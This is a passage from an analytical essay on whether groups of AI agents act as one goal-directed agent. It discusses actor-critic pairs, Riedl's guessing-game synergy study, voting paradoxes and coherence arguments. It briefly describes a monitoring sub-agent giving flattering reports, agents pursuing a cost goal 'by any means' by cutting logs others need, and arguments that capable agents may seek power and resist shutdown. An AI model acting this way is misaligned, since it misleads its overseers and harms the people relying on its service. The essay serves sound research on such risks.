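The first example is the actor-critic method, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and, through it, the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

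Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action 1 does so with probability 0.6. State 0 brings a reward with probability 0.2 and state 1 with probability 0.9. A critic that minimizes its squared error will predict

$$Q(0) = 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41$$

$$Q(1) = 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.62$$

and the actor will choose action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximized reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such probabilities, so the pair is a collective agent with reward as its goal.

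The result explains why the actor and critic together steer the state, even though a standard method for inferring incentives from the detailed diagram suggests that neither has any reason to influence it.

However, the simple model leaves out the critic, so it can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. A critic that always predicted 0.9 for action 0 would make the actor choose action 0 even when action 1 gave a higher reward. Similarly, an orchestrator and the monitoring sub-agent it relies on may act as if they cared about service quality when the sub-agent's reports are accurate. If the reports were flattering, the two would pursue good reports instead.

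### Agents that share a goal but don't form one agent

Giving every agent the same utility function is not always enough to make the group act as a single agent would. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both.

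Jørgensen and colleagues use this example to show that the answer also depends on how the agents reason. If each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick 1, and the single-agent model becomes faithful. Two sub-agents that both want to cut costs could likewise stay with an expensive storage service because moving saves money only if both move.

### Countries as agents

The second example in the paper is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from the country's own pollution $q_c$ up to a point and loses from the world total $Q$. Jørgensen and colleagues test whether a model can replace the citizens with five countries, each maximizing

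$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_c$ to zero gives the country's best choice:

$$q_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{2} - \delta_c Q, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{A_c}{B_c}, \quad \delta_c = \frac{D_c}{B_c}$$

The interventions reduce citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network was trained on 1,000 sets of these changes to translate each set into a new $\alpha_c$ for each country. The model then predicted pollution under 500 new sets. The baseline always predicted the pollution level before any intervention.

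| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. That total has the same form as the country's supposed utility, so the researchers knew in advance that an exact model existed. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed a good fit. Under the last rule, one randomly chosen citizen in each country makes the decision.

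The improvement is a measure of collective agency in the paper's sense, but it is less demanding than it looks. The country model can reproduce any pollution levels at all by setting

$$\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$$

For example, if two countries pollute 3 and 5 and both have $\delta = 0.1$, then $\alpha$ values of 7.6 and 11.6 fit perfectly. The network computes these values from every citizen's change in every country, so it could learn to predict a voting rule that pursued no goal, as long as the rule responded to the changes in a regular way.

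The random dictator probably fails because the network can't know who will be chosen, even though each dictator has a goal of the right form. A stricter test would let $\alpha_c$ depend only on the country's own citizens, so that its reactions to other countries had to follow from its supposed goal.

### Coordination in a guessing game

Another approach is to look for coordination without first proposing a goal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see each other's guesses or learn the size of the group. After each round, they were told only whether the total was too high or too low.

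If ten agents always guess the same whole number, their guesses can only add up to a multiple of ten. If the target is 247, their total will keep jumping between 240 and 250. To reach the target, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, or guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also got a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

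The main analysis looks for synergy, information that several agents' actions provide together but none provides alone. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess in round $t$, relative to an equal share of the target, and $V_t$ is the group's error, one of Riedl's scores is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

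A positive score means that the group's current error tells us more about its next error than the sum of what each guess tells us on its own. In a simpler game, suppose two agents each choose high or low at random, and we track whether their choices match. If they match in the next round exactly when they match in this one, knowing whether they match now gives 1 bit of information about whether they will match next, and knowing either choice alone gives none, so $S = 1$.

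Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data to check that apparent synergy wasn't an accident of the task. One kind of shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. Another rearranged the rounds in time. Riedl also simulated agents that mechanically followed a binary search, to remove patterns that arise without coordination.

### What the prompts changed

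With data corrected for time trends and chance, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions, and the combined test across groups was highly significant. The evidence for any single group is much weaker, because only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. On a second measure, based on pairs of agents, about 32% of groups showed significant synergy. The share was lowest (18%) in the condition where agents had to think about the others.

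The prompts had their clearest effect on a different measure, which is how well three agents' current guesses jointly predict the group's next error. The corrected value was about zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-14}$). Agents in the third condition also differed from one another more consistently, with some regularly guessing higher than others.

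Some of the other results depend on how Riedl processed the data. When he divided guesses into three levels instead of two, the third condition failed the test for synergy between pairs under the time-trend correction ($p = 0.991$), while the other two passed. With the simulated binary searchers as the baseline, only the third condition passed ($p = 0.025$). Riedl considers the second test stricter and attributes the third condition's failure on the first to sparse data. He may be right, but results this sensitive, from a single task, don't support a general claim about groups of language models.

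*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the experiment as an example of agents organizing themselves into goal-directed units with roles that "no principal assigned". Riedl didn't tell any particular agent to guess high or low, but did tell agents in the third prompt to consider who might be guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". So the prompt suggested dividing into roles, and every agent's instructions already included the goal.

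### Why coordination does not identify a goal

Overall success did not differ significantly between the three conditions, even though their patterns of coordination did. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents provide in common) predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs agents that share a goal but contribute different things.

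Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the values mean. If we swap the labels "too high" and "too low" for the next round, the score stays the same. A group that corrects its errors could therefore score the same as one that makes them worse. Riedl chose the group's error as the signal because he knew the task, so he can't use the test to discover the goal.

A group can also have one goal without any synergy. Suppose ten identical agents always make the same choice, high or low, and this choice fully determines the next result. The group's choice provides 1 bit of information, but so does each agent's, so $S = 1 - 10 = -9$. Riedl and Rosas (2026) accept in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that perfectly synchronized copies can provide only redundant information. The score would therefore miss a group of many copies of a model doing the same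 thing for the same purpose, which is the sort of system that people worried about single-minded AI have in mind.

Examining models' internals doesn't yet reliably show whether a group of agents pursues one goal. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for hidden groups by measuring mutual information between internal representations, but only in pairs. Its language-model experiments compared parts of a text inside one small model, not interacting agents.

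### Testing the server system

The behavioral test suits an orchestrated system better because it starts from candidate goals. In the server example, researchers could compare the prompted objective (cut the bill by a fifth without harming service) with the simpler goal of cutting the bill by any means. They should also include an explanation that involves no goal, such as a habit of repeating whatever change last saved money. All three explanations fit the original run reasonably well, at least if the system didn't know that shorter logs could do harm.

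The researchers would then restart the system several times with different incentives and write down in advance what each explanation predicts.

| Change | Prompted objective | Lower the bill by any means | Repeat the last successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log storage becomes free | Leaves the logs alone | Leaves the logs alone | Keeps shortening logs |
| An investigation needs six months of logs | Leaves the logs alone | Shortens logs | Keeps shortening logs |
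| Databases become the largest cost | Tests smaller databases first | Shrinks databases at once | Keeps shortening logs |

The agents must be able to find out about each change, for example from the price list. Otherwise, a failure to respond shows only that they lacked the information. Agents acting out of habit also need earlier actions to repeat, so the runs should restart after the first few log cuts.

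Suppose a forecast based only on earlier runs gets 50% of the system's next actions right, one that also uses the prompted objective gets 60%, and one that instead assumes the goal is to lower the bill by any means gets 80%. The normalized gains are then 0.2 for the prompted objective and 0.6 for lowering the bill, so the prompted objective is the worse description of what the system pursues. The researchers should also try to predict each sub-agent's actions from its own assignment. If the words "reduce the cost of these services" in an assignment account for the log cuts, the researchers may not need to attribute a goal to the whole system to explain them.

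For the information-based test, the researchers could record how much each sub-agent saves every hour and use the total bill as the group signal. An orchestrated system needs one control that Riedl's silent game did not, because the actions of two sub-agents may be correlated only because both received the same instruction. Swapping in messages from another run, as in the control suggested for simulated societies, would show how much the shared instruction matters.

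### Cost, variables and indistinguishable goals

With six changes and 50 runs for each, these tests take 300 runs, or 1,200 hours at four hours per run. The voting simulation takes a few minutes on a laptop.

The information-based test also needs long runs with simple actions. With two levels per agent, Riedl's test on pairs needs enough data to fill a table of $2^4 = 16$ cells, covering both agents' current and next guesses. With five kinds of action, the table would have $5^4 = 625$ cells, many more than a typical run could fill. Larger groups are harder still to test because, according to Riedl and Rosas, a full breakdown of the information into its parts becomes unmanageable with six or more agents. Researchers also don't agree on a single definition of those parts.

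The answer can also depend on which variables the researchers choose. If they model only the monthly bill, the server system may appear to cut costs consistently, while a model that includes every setting may show sub-agents undoing each other's changes. Both descriptions could be accurate at their own level of detail. Researchers who try many variables and report only the one that makes the system look unified will overcount collective agents.

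Even unlimited data might not reveal a unique goal. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything can be modeled as an agent if any utility function is allowed, so researchers have to limit the candidate functions in advance. Even some reasonable candidates predict the same behavior in every situation tested so far. For example, if storage has a fixed price per gigabyte, a system that minimizes its storage bill will act like one that minimizes stored data until someone changes the price. The two motives in the Hugging Face attack were similarly hard to separate because both led agents to the same servers.

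### Whether group agency needs more than predictable behavior

Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-driven behavior is all there is to agency. The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, argue that companies, churches and states can be agents in their own right. On their account, a group agent needs representational states (something like beliefs about the world), motivational states (something like goals), and the ability to process both and act on them.

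A problem from List and Pettit's work shows why this is demanding. Suppose three sub-agents vote on whether a machine is idle, whether its data is unneeded, and whether to shut it down. They agree to shut it down only if it is idle and its data is unneeded.

| | Idle | Data unneeded | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
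| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion. To have a coherent view as a group, the system must detect this conflict and resolve it, possibly by adopting a view that most of its members reject. An orchestrator could do this, but a program that only counts votes could not.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the idea to fully automated corporations, suggesting that they might have representational and motivational states distinct from those of their member agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) objects that an account like List and Pettit's can explain a robot's movements, but that the robot is still not an agent in the full sense because we can attribute beliefs and desires to it only metaphorically.

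Researchers can't settle that objection by experiment, but they can test part of List and Pettit's account. In a composite AI system, shared files may serve as the group's beliefs and goals. To test this, researchers could change a file to say that a busy machine is idle. The file works as a representation for the whole group if the sub-agents then plan together around that statement, but not if they ignore it and each check the machine separately. Researchers could also change the written goal to test whether it motivates the group.

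An observer who only wants to forecast the next log cut doesn't need this evidence if the behavioral model predicts well. The evidence matters more for List and Pettit's other question, whether to hold the group itself responsible for its actions.

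## Whether coherence arguments should be about stated goals or realized behavior

Much of the concern about single-minded AI rests on coherence arguments, which try to show that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximizing the expected value of one utility function. People who make these arguments usually have a single agent in mind. In a composite AI system, the arguments could apply to the goal stated in the prompt or to the choices its agents make together, and one can be consistent while the other isn't.

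### From circular preferences to expected utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person has a mushroom slice and pays a cent to swap it for pineapple. They then accept a free swap to onions and another back to mushrooms, which leaves them with their original slice and one cent less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better. He also quotes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of a person with circular preferences among three cities, who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

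Inconsistent trade-offs waste resources too. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. To avoid such waste, his choices must be consistent with a single price per life, setting aside complications with options too large for his budget. Similar reasoning about gambles leads to weighting each outcome by its probability.

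The philosopher Elliott Thornley reconstructs the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), in order to criticize it:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximizing expected utility.

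Many writers then add that these agents will probably seek power and resist being shut down. Yudkowsky expects that people won't be able to spot the mistakes of an AI much more intelligent than they are, but he doesn't claim that any agent will be perfectly coherent, since working out the best choice often takes too much computation.

### Three consistent agents with a circular majority

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose the sub-agents in the server example have to choose between three storage providers, A, B and C, and each sub-agent ranks them consistently.

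| Sub-agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | A | B | C |
| Settings | B | C | A |
| Monitoring | C | A | B |

The orchestrator settles each question by majority vote. Billing and monitoring prefer A to B, billing and settings prefer B to C, and settings and monitoring prefer C to A. If the system starts with A and each switch costs one unit of money, a majority will vote to pay for a switch to C, then to B, then back to A. The system then has A again but three fewer units of money, which all three sub-agents consider worse than never having switched.

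Circular majorities are uncommon if the agents' rankings are unrelated. Three agents can rank three options in $6^3 = 216$ ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a circular majority. Copies of one model will probably agree more often than unrelated agents would, but giving them conflicting roles could make circular majorities more common.

For the loss to occur, the switches must also come in an unlucky order, and the system must vote on each offer without looking ahead. Changing prices could produce that order by accident, or a supplier could arrange it on purpose. Wang and colleagues mention this kind of exploitation as a security risk for models without stable preferences.

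The orchestrator could avoid the problem with a different voting rule. If each first choice earned two points and each second choice earned one, all three providers would tie at three points, and the system would have no reason to pay for a switch. The sub-agents' rankings and prompts would stay the same, so reading the prompts wouldn't show whether the system will waste money this way.

### Why coherence depends on choices

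The best reason to apply coherence arguments to realized behavior is that losses come from what a system does. The system loses three units over the three migrations even if its prompt contains a single, consistent goal.

The same is true of trade-offs. Suppose the billing agent accepts an extra hour of expected outage to save $200, while the settings agent spends $500 to avoid one. Reversing both decisions would save $300 with the same expected outage. The system's instructions are to cut costs "without harming service", which doesn't set a price on an hour of outage. Each decision may look reasonable to the agent that made it.

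Yudkowsky's version is already about outward behavior. He points out that the hospital administrator's choices can fit a price on a life even if the administrator has no figure in mind and thinks it taboo to set one.

However, the record of choices alone doesn't determine what counts as a loss. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. If one of the server system's goals were to try every provider, spending three units to do so might be reasonable. But the engineer who wrote the prompt wanted a lower bill, and by that standard the money was wasted. The stated goal therefore still matters as a standard for judging the choices.

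### A utility function for any behavior

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that the conclusion of the coherence argument tells us very little. For any system, we can define a utility function

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system maximizes this function whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches. The server system's three storage switches also maximize such a function, one that awards a point for each switch when it happens. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his reasoning in three steps: all behavior maximizes some utility function, not all behavior is goal-directed, and so maximizing some utility function doesn't make behavior goal-directed.

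The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah. She describes goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. As her title indicates, she thinks the arguments show a force toward such behavior, which is a weaker claim than that every capable agent will become goal-directed.

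Training is one plausible source of such a force. If reward depends on the final bill, runs in which the system pays for pointless switches score worse, and training makes them less likely. But training can correct only mistakes that occur in the training tasks, and it can change only the parts of the system that learn. It wouldn't change a voting rule that a developer wrote into the orchestrator's program, for example.

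Another reply to Shah is to restrict which utility functions count. If utility may depend only on which provider the system ends up with, the majority's choices would require

$$U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$$

which is impossible. The restriction gives the claim some content. Five providers make ten pairs, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of choices, and only 120 of them fit a ranking without ties. Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude some trivial goals, by requiring an agent's behavior to differ between situations.

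Someone who makes this restriction has to explain why the system should care only about outcomes. The company in the server example also cares how the agents work, since its procedure requires them to test each change on a copy first. If a test finds nothing wrong, the final state is the same as without the test, except that the company has paid for it. Under a utility function over final states, that test is a waste. But if utility can depend on the entire history, some utility function will again fit any behavior.

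In a comment on Thornley's post, Shah says there are plausible arguments that future AI systems will be goal-directed, but that these arguments don't come from coherence theorems. That seems right. For a composite AI system, evidence that training or its developers have pushed it toward certain outcomes would be more useful than knowing that some utility function fits its behavior.

### What the theorems leave out

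Thornley makes a different objection, which is that no theorem establishes the argument's first premise. The theorem that people cite most often, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about preferences between lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes. We can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
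- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

None of these four conditions is about losing money. Some of the other theorems people cite concern only beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Philosophers have tried to defend the conditions by describing trades that would exploit an agent that violates them, but those defenses need further assumptions.

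Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent that doesn't prefer either of two options may be indifferent, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap. We can tell which by slightly improving one option. Suppose the server system has no preference between a cheap provider and a reliable one. A further discount of one dollar will make it prefer the cheap one if it is indifferent, but may not if it has a preferential gap.

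Such a system might accept an offer of the reliable provider in place of the cheap one, then accept the cheap one back at a slightly higher price, and so end up worse off than it began. But its preferences don't force it to accept both offers. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that the system likes less than one it has already turned down. He shows that this policy protects an agent from every trap of this kind without making it act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead.

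Composite AI systems can easily have preferential gaps. Suppose the three sub-agents switch providers only if all of them agree. The system then stays with A, because one sub-agent objects to each proposed switch, and a one-dollar discount probably won't change any sub-agent's ranking. We can't represent these group preferences as maximizing expected utility. But no one can exploit the system through a series of switches, because it accepts only switches that are an improvement for every sub-agent.

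Thornley's policy is harder for a composite AI system to follow when its agents choose arbitrarily between options they can't compare. The system has to remember which options it turned down, but a new sub-agent with an empty context has no record of them. It might accept the cheap provider at the higher price just after the system had left that provider. The system could therefore become exploitable because its memory failed, even if no agent's preferences changed. A shared list of rejected offers would fix this.

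If the majority is circular and the system has left provider A for C, however, the policy forbids a move to B because the majority likes B less than A. The system then stops after one switch, but only by refusing B, which the majority prefers to C. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case because the majority's preferences aren't transitive.

There is less disagreement about circular preferences than about the full coherence argument. In the comments on Thornley's post, Shah gives a short proof that an agent can't have circular preferences if no sequence of trades can exploit it. Thornley accepts the proof, but replies that having no circular preferences falls well short of maximizing expected utility. So the majority example shows a real loss even if Thornley is right, but avoiding that loss wouldn't make the system maximize a single goal.

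### What a record of choices can miss

Applying coherence arguments to behavior means treating revealed preference as a theory of goals. A composite AI system's goal would then be whatever ranking fits its choices, even if its prompt stated a different goal.

The ranking may not hold in new situations. When the system shortened the logs of forty-one services, it seemed to rank cheap storage above old records, but it never had to choose for a service under investigation, whose records would have been worth more. Choices also depend on beliefs, and the sub-agent may not have known that anyone used old logs.

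The ranking also depends on how an observer describes the options. Two observers can read identical logs and disagree about whether the three storage switches are circular. The switches are circular if A counts as the same option at the beginning and the end, but not if "A before trying the others" and "A after trying the others" count as separate options.

They could partly settle this by agreeing on a list of options in advance and testing the ranking on new choices. Suppose the system chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. If it has a stable ranking, these four choices determine what it will choose in the other six pairs. A system that chose at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six predictions. A utility function made up to fit past actions would give no such predictions, because it could assign any value to the next action.

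A stated goal helps cause a system's behavior, so it can contain information that the record of past behavior lacks. If the engineer raises the savings target from a fifth to a third, the logs from earlier runs won't reflect the change, but the orchestrator will read the new target at the start of the next run. The TerraLingua and stock-trading experiments showed that the effect of a new prompt on behavior varies, so someone has to test it for each system.

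### Replacing, keeping or testing stated goals

There are at least three positions on what to do with the stated goal. The table applies each of them to the storage switches.

| Position | What the storage switches show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the stated goal with realized choices | The system has no consistent ranking of providers | Poor guidance when the prompt changes |
| Keep the stated goal as the object | The system has a consistent goal but pursued it badly | A consistent prompt doesn't prevent losses |
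| Treat the stated goal as a hypothesis | The goal is a good description only if it improves forecasts | Requires repeated runs and an agreed baseline |

Stated goals are a poor basis for a coherence argument. The prompt "minimize costs" is consistent even if the system that receives it ignores it. Stated goals are still useful for other purposes. An engineer can check a prompt for contradictions before any agent acts, and a company may want to judge a system by what it was supposed to do.

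Replacing the stated goal works better for finding waste, since an auditor can search the logs for circular switches or inconsistent prices. It works less well for forecasting a system whose instructions change often.

If the stated goal is a hypothesis, researchers can measure its value with the normalized gain that Mayne and colleagues used for explanations. Suppose a simple baseline predicts 40% of a system's choices. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

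| Forecast based on | Same prompt as before | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Record of past choices | 80% correct (gain 0.67) | 45% correct (gain 0.08) |
| Stated goal | 60% correct (gain 0.33) | 65% correct (gain 0.42) |

A forecaster with these results should rely mainly on the system's past behavior while the prompt stays the same, and mainly on its stated goal after the prompt changes. Using both might be better.

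This seems the best of the three positions for predicting behavior. It also explains how arguments about AI risk can reasonably use the stated goal. If "lower the bill" keeps predicting what a system does under new conditions, there is some reason to ask whether the system would acquire resources or resist interference to lower the bill further. Whether it wastes resources is a separate question, which we have to answer by examining its choices.

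### What measurements of coherence have to do with the theorems

Two well-known attempts to measure coherence use the word in different senses. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a small, informal survey. Some people ranked animals, humans, AI models and organizations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single goal explains their behavior. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. He proposed that AI systems might also become less coherent, or more of a "hot mess", as they become more intelligent.

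The survey is useful here because it treated an organization as one entity that could be more or less coherent. But it measured opinions, and the raters may have known of more inconsistencies in the intelligent entities because newspapers report the contradictions of governments and companies in far more detail than those of insects. They could also have judged an organization partly by its stated mission.

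The connection to the theorems is also loose. A moth that keeps circling a lamp is easy to describe, but it wastes energy every time. A government may look chaotic because it serves many aims at once, even if it never spends resources only to end up where it started. To test for dominated strategies, Sohl-Dickstein would have needed a record of each entity's choices and the resources they used up.

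Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured AI models' errors directly. They divided error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a system should cut a bill by 20% but cuts it by 28% in every run. Its squared error of 64 comes entirely from its 8-point bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another system cuts the bill by 12% in half of its runs and 28% in the rest. It is right on average, so its squared error, also 64, comes entirely from variance, and its error-incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues compare consistent failures to misalignment and erratic ones to industrial accidents.

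More capable models in the study made fewer errors overall. As models became more capable, their errors became less incoherent on easy tasks but tended to become more incoherent on hard ones. This is some evidence against the idea that capable models will mostly fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, at least on the tasks tested.

However, a higher share of variance doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more erratic. If a model's squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and its variance from 40 to 20, its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, even though its variance has halved. Someone deciding whether to trust the model should look at the amounts of squared bias and variance as well as the share.

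Error-incoherence can also lead to the opposite conclusion from the theorems. The three sub-agents in the storage example vote the same way every time, so their choices have no variance. At least one of the three majority choices must be wrong under any consistent ranking, but this error is all bias, so the system has an error-incoherence of 0 even though it pays to cycle through the same options. Conversely, an agent that flips a coin between two equally good free options would vary from run to run without losing anything.

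This matters for composite AI systems because combining several attempts can reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues found that this ensembling and larger reasoning budgets both lower error-incoherence. For example, if one attempt has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 48, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging four independent attempts reduces the variance to 12 and the error-incoherence to 43%, while the bias stays the same. Majority voting can also make each decision more stable, but if the voters rank the options differently, it can create the circular preferences criticized in coherence arguments.

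Wang and colleagues counted circles in models' task choices and found fewer in more capable models. This measure is closer to the theorems. With three options and no ties, two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular, so a model choosing at random would produce a circle 25% of the time. Researchers could give a whole team the same sort of choices and compare its rate of circles with those of its members. They should also charge the team for each switch, since a team with circular preferences may lose nothing if its orchestrator remembers which options it has already left.
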